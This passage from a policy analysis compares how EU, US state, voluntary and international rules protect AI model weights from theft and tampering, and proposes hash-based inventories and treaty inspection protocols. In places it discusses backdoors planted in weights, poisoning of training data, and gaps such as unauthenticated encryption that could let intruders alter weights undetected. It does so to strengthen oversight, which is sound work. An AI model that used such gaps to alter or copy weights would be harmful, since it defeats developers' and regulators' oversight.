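2. It controls access to those devices and receives an alert if someone copies weights to a device it doesn't manage. The stated aim is to prevent such copying, but an alert may come too late for that.
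3. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and keeps the keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. The words "as appropriate" qualify this duty.
4. It decrypts weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.
5. It runs weights in protected hardware that can attest to its software, again "as appropriate".
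6. It admits only necessary staff to data centers and regularly inspects the sites for unauthorized people and devices. No interval is given.

A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, as long as it justifies the choice in a report to the Commission's AI Office. This is sensible because technology changes quickly, but it means that an assessor can't fail a developer solely because a measure is missing.

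The developer also has to recheck its list of programs and people authorized to access the weights at least every six months, which is one of the few fixed intervals in the appendix. It has to make the weights harder to extract, for example by limiting the rate of output. The code sets no specific rate, so limits of 1 gigabit a second and 1 megabit a second could both satisfy it, although copying the 2-terabyte model would take hours under the first and months under the second.

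Tampering gets much less attention. Signatories check the backgrounds of people who can write to the weights and check training data for signs of tampering, but they don't have to compare stored weights with an approved version. The encryption doesn't have to be authenticated either, so a developer could meet the 256-bit requirement with a method that lets an intruder flip bits undetected.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little that isn't already public, but not for tampering, because an intruder who plants a backdoor in a second-tier model harms its customers just as much. The exemption also covers more closed models each time a stronger open-weight model appears. The commitment ends when a developer publishes its weights, so it gives Mistral no reason to sign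 Large 4's weights.

Signatories send the AI Office a report that describes each version of the model. They must update it before they release a deliberate change that they judge undermines their safety case. The code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form with a line for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash for a downloadable model or a web address for one offered as a service. Developers provide this evidence "where available". A web address shows where a model is, but the files behind it can change.

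Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Ordinary theft, such as when hackers trick an employee and copy the files, is probably meant to count, because the code's definition of exfiltration includes access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor". The reporting rule is awkwardly worded, though, because it covers breaches to which the involvement of the developer's model "led", and the model does not cause a theft of this kind.

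### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. Fines are for breaking the act, because the code is voluntary.

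The Commission first used these powers on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, and a request does not establish that a company broke the law. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but that number probably refers to the second set of requests.

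If the replies are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. Documents and access to the model would reveal a good deal about its behavior, but someone would have to search the storage systems to test whether the registry of copies is complete. Staff are also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

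### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies mainly to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This covers tampering and theft by insiders and outsiders.

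The company chooses the practices, however. It could satisfy the law by committing in its framework to a hash check on every server, or only to industry-standard security. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework. That maximum is about ten minutes of revenue for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The definition includes unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". This clause of SB 53 doesn't require a report if a foreign intelligence service copies the weights and nobody is hurt. It also doesn't cover a backdoor discovered before it injures anyone.

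The whistleblower chapter defines these incidents more broadly, to include damage to property. That definition mainly determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

The threshold of 10^26 operations leaves another gap, because a developer with more efficient methods could train a very capable model below it. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is 10^25 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

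New York's legislature passed a stronger rule on weights in 2025. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to report theft, unauthorized access or accidental release of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's text, including the condition that an incident must result in death or injury. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

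SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same weights clause and nearly the same definition of an incident. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Its reporting deadline and maximum penalties match New York's. It also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). An earlier draft of California's bill required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law requires none.

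From 1 January 2027, the Illinois law requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state, covering ownership and contact details. From 1 January 2028, it also requires them to have a framework and hire an auditor. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so Brundage and colleagues' concern about auditors who hope for future work still applies.

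The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits do little to hinder a hash check. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report covers whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law, so if the developer's framework is vague, the audit can confirm only that the developer met those vague commitments.

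Illinois and California can both let developers follow a federal rule instead of parts of the state law. Illinois accepts only a federal document that requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in its own law, so a voluntary federal program would not qualify.

### Voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments came before all of these laws. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made promises to the White House that included limiting access to unreleased weights to staff whose jobs required it, setting up a program to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in an appropriately secure environment. The commitments did not mention unauthorized changes to weights, and nobody was assigned to check compliance.

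At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies similarly promised to invest in safeguards for unreleased weights and to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The second promise had more lasting effect. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they found that the major developers already published such frameworks as an industry practice, though some reported too little. The law made the frameworks binding.

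On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to Reuters, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies have to hire their auditors up to a month before they know the standards the auditors may have to apply.

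This deadline is a year earlier than the one in Illinois, so auditors could use 2027 to learn how to inspect a frontier developer before an audit becomes a legal duty. Whether they look at weights will depend on the January standards. The accord is only a promise, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking the law.

### Company frameworks

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers with the EU code. It listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Companies revise these frameworks often, but the versions listed, dated April to September 2025, show how much their promises on weights differed.

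Google DeepMind matched RAND's security levels to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic committed to stopping most non-state attackers once a model reached its ASL-3 level. xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. OpenAI tied stronger security controls to a capability category it calls High. For its most dangerous category, Meta promised to restrict access to a small number of experts and prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Outsiders would struggle to show that Meta had broken this promise, because the company knows best what is practicable for it.

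These promises are mainly about theft, and the companies made them before the events of 2026. OpenAI has since cut whole research clusters off from the internet, which goes well beyond its earlier practice.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all the frameworks would have reached only 52 percent. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so a low one doesn't prove that a company guards its weights badly. They are also based on what companies wrote, and some may do more than they publish.

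### The clauses compared

The table shows what each instrument requires for weights.

| Instrument | Theft | Tampering | Records | Running version | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Yes, in detail | Partly, through staff checks and data checks | Registry of copies; descriptions of versions; hash optional | No | AI Office, mostly from documents; outside reviews in some cases | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the act |
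| California SB 53 | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | Yes, by methods the developer chooses | Published framework and release reports | No | No routine check; the Attorney General enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | As in California | No | State officials | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, plus yearly audit reports | No | Independent auditor, from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
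| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No | Nobody | No penalty |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, in general terms | No | Published frameworks | No | Nobody | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Depends on the January standards | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
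| Company frameworks, late 2025 | Yes, against attackers the company chooses | Little | Varies | Varies | Mostly the company | State penalties, where a law makes the framework binding |

The column on running versions has the fewest entries, although the check is not especially difficult. The EU's measure on attested hardware comes closest to requiring it, but a developer could use such hardware to keep intruders out without ever comparing the weights inside with those its safety report describes.

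### Testing three of the clauses

The EU's requirement for a registry of copies is the strongest of these clauses. Every device and location that stores unreleased weights must be listed, so two assessors who found the same unlisted backup would reach the same verdict. A drafter would still need to specify who searches, how and how often, and whether a server that holds weights only in memory "stores" them. Adding a hash to each entry would let assessors check that the listed copies are the right ones.

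The encryption measure is of middling strength because assessors would agree on some cases but not others. Two assessors would agree that 128-bit encryption falls short of 256-bit security. But they could disagree about a developer that leaves its hourly checkpoints unencrypted on an isolated network because encryption slows down training. One could fail the developer because the code states that weights are "always encrypted", while the other could pass it because the same sentence adds "as appropriate". The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk, which doesn't settle the disagreement. Without "as appropriate", or with a short list of permitted exceptions, the measure would be as strong as the registry.

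The weights clause that the three states share is the weakest. The law sets no minimum standard, so two assessors could easily agree that a developer has published a description of its security practices, but not on whether those practices are good enough. An auditor's ability to prove a breach therefore depends on the developer's own wording. Suppose Company A promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, and Company B promises "robust, industry-leading safeguards". If one employee at each company copies the weights alone, an auditor can show that Company A broke its promise, but Company B can argue that its safeguards were still robust.

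The company with the more precise framework therefore faces a greater risk of a penalty, which gives its lawyers a reason to make the next version vaguer. Templates make vague frameworks easy to write. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a sample framework with example language and blank sections. This helps companies that want to comply, but a complete document doesn't show an assessor that the system it describes works.

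Legislators could remove much of this incentive by requiring each framework to name a test and a pass mark for every practice it describes. They could also require developers to include the hash of the released weights in the report they already publish with each new model. Illinois requires large developers to put the safety summaries in that report in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about the model. A 64-digit hash would fit there, and auditors could use it to identify the weights those claims are about.

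## Whether international bodies could adopt such standards

Each of these laws and codes applies in one state or one bloc, but people in any country can download an open-weight model once it is released. Governments that wanted the same requirements for weights everywhere could adopt a technical standard, have their national AI institutes test models in the same way, or negotiate a treaty that provides for inspectors.

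| | Technical standard | Shared practice among AI institutes | Treaty with inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Experts from companies, governments and universities | Staff of the institutes | Government negotiators |
| Who votes | National standards bodies | Nobody; each institute decides for itself | Each state, by joining or staying out |
| Who checks | The company or an auditor it hires, unless a law adds a regulator | The institutes, with the access that developers allow | Inspectors from other states or an international body |
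| How long it takes | About two to four years | Months | Years of negotiation, plus time to build equipment |

### ETSI's two texts

ETSI is a European standards body with members on other continents, including Australian government agencies. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, at least four members must support a proposal before a committee of members can draft the text. A technical specification needs only that committee's approval, but a European Standard also needs 71 percent of a weighted vote among national standards organizations. ETSI allows 90 days for that stage.

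ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, has 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to the disposal of old models. Wired-Gov traces it to a British government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI turned this material into a technical specification in April 2025. National bodies approved it as a European Standard in December, and ETSI published it in January 2026. The national bodies had until 30 September to issue it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting one.

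ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the computers that train and run models. ETSI worked on it from December 2023 until May 2026. In this document, only "shall" marks a requirement.

| Text and subject | Wording | How specific it is |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223, secrecy | Developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential | Weak, because assessors can disagree about "proportionate" |
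| EN 304 223, hashes | Developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components" that they make available to others | Strong, though it names no hash function and doesn't define "components" |
| EN 304 223, versions | Organizations need processes and tools to "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure their assets" | Middling, because an assessor can find the tools but has no list of what they must record |
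| TS 104 033, secrecy | Platforms "shall assure the confidentiality of models and datasets" in storage and in transit | Middling, with no method or key length |
| TS 104 033, running version | Platforms "should support for verifying integrity of AI model" before using it | Only a recommendation, so a platform can't fail |

The hash requirement is the easiest of these to test, but it covers only components that the developer hands over. A company that downloads Mistral Large 4 would receive hashes under this rule, but a customer who uses a closed model through its developer's servers would not, because that customer never receives the weights.

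Other parts of EN 304 223 are relevant to the faults described earlier. Operators "shall" tell users before updating a model, so a company following the standard would have had to announce the GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance. Developers "shall" also document where they got public training data, because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. ETSI recommends recording the web address and date for each source, which would let a developer check whether a reported poisoning attack had affected its own data.

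*AI Security Priorities* recommends that standards for isolating weights specify controls with measurable properties, and gives "adequately protect" as an example of wording to avoid. ETSI's phrase "proportionate protections" is hardly better. It is probably vague because ETSI wrote the standard for every organization that builds or deploys AI, except academics who do so only for research. A standard written for a few frontier developers could set specific numbers.

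ETSI doesn't inspect anyone, but it has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity with EN 304 223. CADE's *The European Telecommunications Standards Institute publishes specification on continuous conformity assessment* (2026) describes another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, for auditing AI systems that change over time. That approach would suit weights because an automatic check could run each time a developer produces a new hash.

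A government can also make a standard binding by writing it into law. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) cites Australia, which based mandatory rules for smart devices on an earlier ETSI standard. The rules took effect on 4 March 2026. Australia didn't need a treaty to do this, and it could do the same with EN 304 223.

### ISO/IEC standards

ISO and the IEC write AI standards together in joint committees of national standards bodies. Under ISO's published rules, a project starts when a majority of a committee's participating countries vote for it and at least five nominate experts. The experts draft the standard as individuals, not as national delegates. The final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

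Suppose 36 countries participate in the committee and 12 others also vote. The draft would need yes votes from 24 of the 36, and 13 no votes out of the 48 would block it. Neither the United States nor China could by itself block a standard for model weights, and neither would have to use one it had voted against.

ISO allows up to 36 months to develop a standard, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. The most relevant standard, ISO/IEC 27090, took longer, from 2022 to October 2026, according to *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IsecT. The standard describes at least a dozen kinds of attack on AI systems, including model theft and poisoning, and gives about a page of advice on each. It is guidance, so a developer can't pass or fail it. IsecT also finds that it largely disregards accidents and insiders, which leaves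 out corrupted files and an employee acting alone who copies the weights.

In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI with benchmarks and simulated attacks. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that more than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, attended the committee meeting where the proposal was up for discussion. That makes ISO/IEC a natural place to develop a standard that both the United States and China could use, although this proposal covers how a model behaves, not whether its files are the correct ones.

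*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls formal ISO processes sluggish compared with advances in AI. A developer that releases a major model every 110 days would release about 13 in the four years that ISO/IEC 27090 took. This delay is a serious problem for a standard on dangerous capabilities, but less so for one on weights. SHA-256 has been a US standard for more than 20 years, and a rule that servers must reject files with the wrong hash would apply equally to all 13 models.

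### NIST's overlays and the choice of a common text

NIST is preparing overlays that adapt its SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists model weights among the components the overlays will address. The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and one of the five planned is for AI developers. As of 20 October 2026, the project had produced a concept paper (August 2025) and an annotated outline (January 2026) of an overlay for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. It had not produced a draft for developers, so nobody can yet judge how specific that overlay's requirements for weights will be.

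Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI institute, to write voluntary standards for frontier developers. These would cover confidentiality and integrity, and include checks of the deployed weights and system prompt.

The NIST catalogue would be attractive as a common international text because it is free and the SL3 and SL5 controls already adapt it to weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists it beside an ISO/IEC standard as baseline security for model developers, so a company could plausibly start from either. But NIST alone decides what the catalogue contains, and foreigners can only comment on drafts. American politics also affects its vocabulary. In October 2026 NIST renamed the overlay project because an executive order had required agencies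 to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

A better plan would be to put a short set of requirements for weights to a vote in ETSI or ISO/IEC, and list the matching NIST controls in an annex as one way to comply. A national text can become an international standard this way. EN 304 223 grew out of a British government code, and the government plans to revise that code to match the standard.

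China's best-known rules for generative AI contain little about weights. The basic security requirements that its cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 set exact pass marks, mainly for content. For example, assessors must read at least 4,000 random items of training text, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. The clause closest to covering weights requires a company that builds on someone else's base model to use one filed with the authorities. An inspector would need the filed version's hash to check that the company was running it.

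China could also adopt an ISO/IEC standard as a national standard. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which scores countries on AI governance, counts a country that adopts an international standard word for word as having a national one.

### Shared practice among national AI institutes

Several governments have institutes that test frontier models, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. *Beyond the Binary* argues that the International AI Safety Network, which links some of them, has significant promise. The institutes can agree on a method without a formal vote and change it when it stops working. But most developers give them access voluntarily, and a developer that dislikes the method may be able to withdraw that access. China was not among the network's founding members in 2024.

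The simplest shared practice would be for institutes to print the hash of the tested weights in every report, or to state that they couldn't confirm it. Staff could then see whether two institutes had tested the same version and could combine their results.

The institutes could also all test the same files to check whether their tests are repeatable. Suppose two of them each draw 1,000 questions from the same large pool, and the model would answer 80 percent of the pool correctly. If they run the test the same way, their scores will usually be within about 3.5 points of each other. If one reports 80 percent and the other 73, they are probably running the test differently, and should find out why before a regulator relies on the results. They could also share the blind test for backdoors described earlier, with one institute planting backdoors in an open-weight model and the others searching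 for them.

*Beyond the Binary* also recommends the UK institute's "safety case" approach, in which a developer makes precise claims about a system and supports them with evidence and argument. Each claim about a model's weights should include their hash.

### Treaty verification

States may hesitate to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, argues that verification could be crucial for this reason. It finds that researchers have proposed many mechanisms but have not worked out how to combine them, and have examined few implementation questions in detail.

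*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzes 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Treaties among many states used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time. The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members should have its own inspectorate, but a figure slightly under half supports this less firmly than the paper suggests. An agreement limited to the United States and China could probably use mutual inspection.

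Inspectors could confirm which weights a server is running without seeing them:

1. The developer gives the inspectors the root hash of the approved model.
2. Both sides examine a machine and place it in a guarded room. The developer loads a copy of the weights, and the machine confirms that they produce the declared hash.
3. The inspectors pick a server at random and send a new random number to the server and to the guarded machine.
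4. The server hashes the random number together with the weights in its memory. The machine does the same with its copy, in the same order.
5. The machine compares the two results and displays only "match" or "mismatch".

As in attestation, the random number prevents the server from reusing an old answer. The developer would insist on the one-word display because a dishonest hashing program could leak other data in a 32-byte result. Leaking the 2-terabyte model at 32 bytes per check would take 62.5 billion checks, but a single check could leak the 256-bit key that decrypts it. The inspectors would worry that a server with the wrong weights could forward the random number to one with the right weights and return its answer. To prevent this, they would have to cut the server's other connections during the check or rely on attestation of the hashing program.

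*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data center that both sides have verified, where checks can run on secret data. The guarded machine is a small version of this. In one of the paper's designs, chips with features similar to confidential computing prove what they ran. In the other, network devices record cryptographic commitments to the data passing between groups of chips. Like a hash, a commitment fixes the data without revealing it, so the neutral center can later test whether the developer's account is true.

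Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could make a few important data centers verifiable in about a year, and that a more robust, wider system would take one to three years of intense effort. They say it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build the neutral center, because it would have to be highly secure and open to constant monitoring by both sides. Checking only hashes would require much less than their full scheme, which is meant to verify rules about any computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, so a treaty could rely on inspections at first.

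A treaty on identifying models and recording changes to them would probably be easier to negotiate than one on keeping weights secret. Each government benefits when its own developers' weights are hard to steal, but its intelligence agencies may want to be able to steal its rival's. The first kind of treaty wouldn't require either government to help protect the other's secrets.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

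The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Much of this work is accounting. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, an amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

The same accounts for weights might start with 40 registered copies. The developer makes 10 and deletes 15, so inspectors should find 35. If they find 36, someone made a copy without recording it. If one has the wrong hash, someone changed it. But if a thief copied the model to a drive and took it away, all 35 copies would still be there and every hash would match, so an inventory can reveal unrecorded changes on the premises but not theft by copying.

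Weights are easier to identify exactly than plutonium. An inspector who measures 800 kilograms of plutonium with an error of 1 percent can't be sure that 8 kilograms aren't missing, whereas a hash has no measurement error. But a hash can't detect theft, because copying weights leaves the original unchanged. For that, inspectors would need an equivalent of the IAEA's cameras and seals, such as meters on every connection leaving the weight enclave. They could also count the chips, since stealing one would reduce the count. Harack and colleagues focus on chips partly because verifiable controls are easier to place on a physical object than on data or algorithms.

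Inspectors cannot easily prove that no undeclared models exist. They could confirm every declared model and miss an undeclared one in another building. Finding it would depend on other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use and whistleblower reports.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three ways the comparison with arms control fails. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, instead of testing for a banned substance. They could earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at a frontier developer, compared with $80,000 to $130,000 at the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continual revision.

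All three problems are smaller for a check on weights. Whether a file matches its declared hash is a factual question, like whether a substance is present. A competent systems engineer can run the test, and the procedure would need little change for a new generation of models.

A hash mismatch could also trigger an inspection automatically. Under past treaties, a state usually had to accuse another before a special inspection, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that states did not do this when the violator had a powerful patron. The researchers propose automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity, but a hash mismatch would be a less ambiguous signal.

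### Weights as a first commitment

Even without a treaty, a company suffers if its best model is stolen or if it has to tell customers that it can't find every copy of a poisoned one. Governments would therefore be asking for something that companies already partly want, which is unusual in arms control.

Hashing, signing and version records also cost little compared with defenses against state attackers, such as isolated networks. A first agreement could require an inventory, signed manifests, hash checks when weights are loaded, and release records. It could leave SL5 protection for a later agreement.

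Other commitments also depend on identifying weights exactly. If governments agreed that no developer may release a model until it has passed a test for helping people make biological weapons, a developer could submit one set of weights and release another. Inspectors would need exact identification to notice. The same applies to a promise to withdraw a model, pause its training or keep it off military systems.

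An agreement on weights might let governments claim that they had dealt with AI and put off harder commitments. A model that is correctly stored, signed and identified can still help someone build a weapon, and officials who have just signed one agreement may feel less pressure to negotiate another. Governments could reduce this risk by naming the next subject, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and setting a date for talks, though such dates are easy to miss. Weaker commitments have a mixed record. Company frameworks became binding in California, but New York's amendments weakened its reporting rule before it took effect. The risk is a better reason to write the next step into the agreement than to have no agreement.

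Outside audits would burden small developers far more than hashing and signing, which cost almost nothing. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each takes eight seconds to hash at 2 gigabytes a second. A $300,000 audit would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a company that earns $3 million, but less than a thousandth of 1 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Outside audits should therefore apply only above a threshold of revenue or capability, and smaller developers could publish signed manifests instead. ETSI lets every developer choose "proportionate" measures, which spares small companies but also lets the largest ones argue for weaker measures.

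Limits on access and outbound data have no purpose for open-weight models, because anyone can download the files, and the developer can't check which version people are running. ETSI accepts that some of its provisions are less applicable to open-source models. But if the baseline exempted open models altogether, developers of closed models would face scrutiny that developers of equally capable open models would not. *Beyond the Binary* warns against this kind of two-tier outcome under the EU's AI Act.

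For open-weight models, the requirements can apply to whoever holds the weights at each stage. Before release, the developer would protect its checkpoints, keep version records and test the model, as any other developer would. At release it would publish a signed manifest. After that, each company that runs the model for customers would check its servers against the manifest, and anyone who modified the weights would have to sign the new version under their own name. Nobody can make every anonymous user do this, but a regulator could require it of cloud companies and large businesses, whose servers an assessor can visit.
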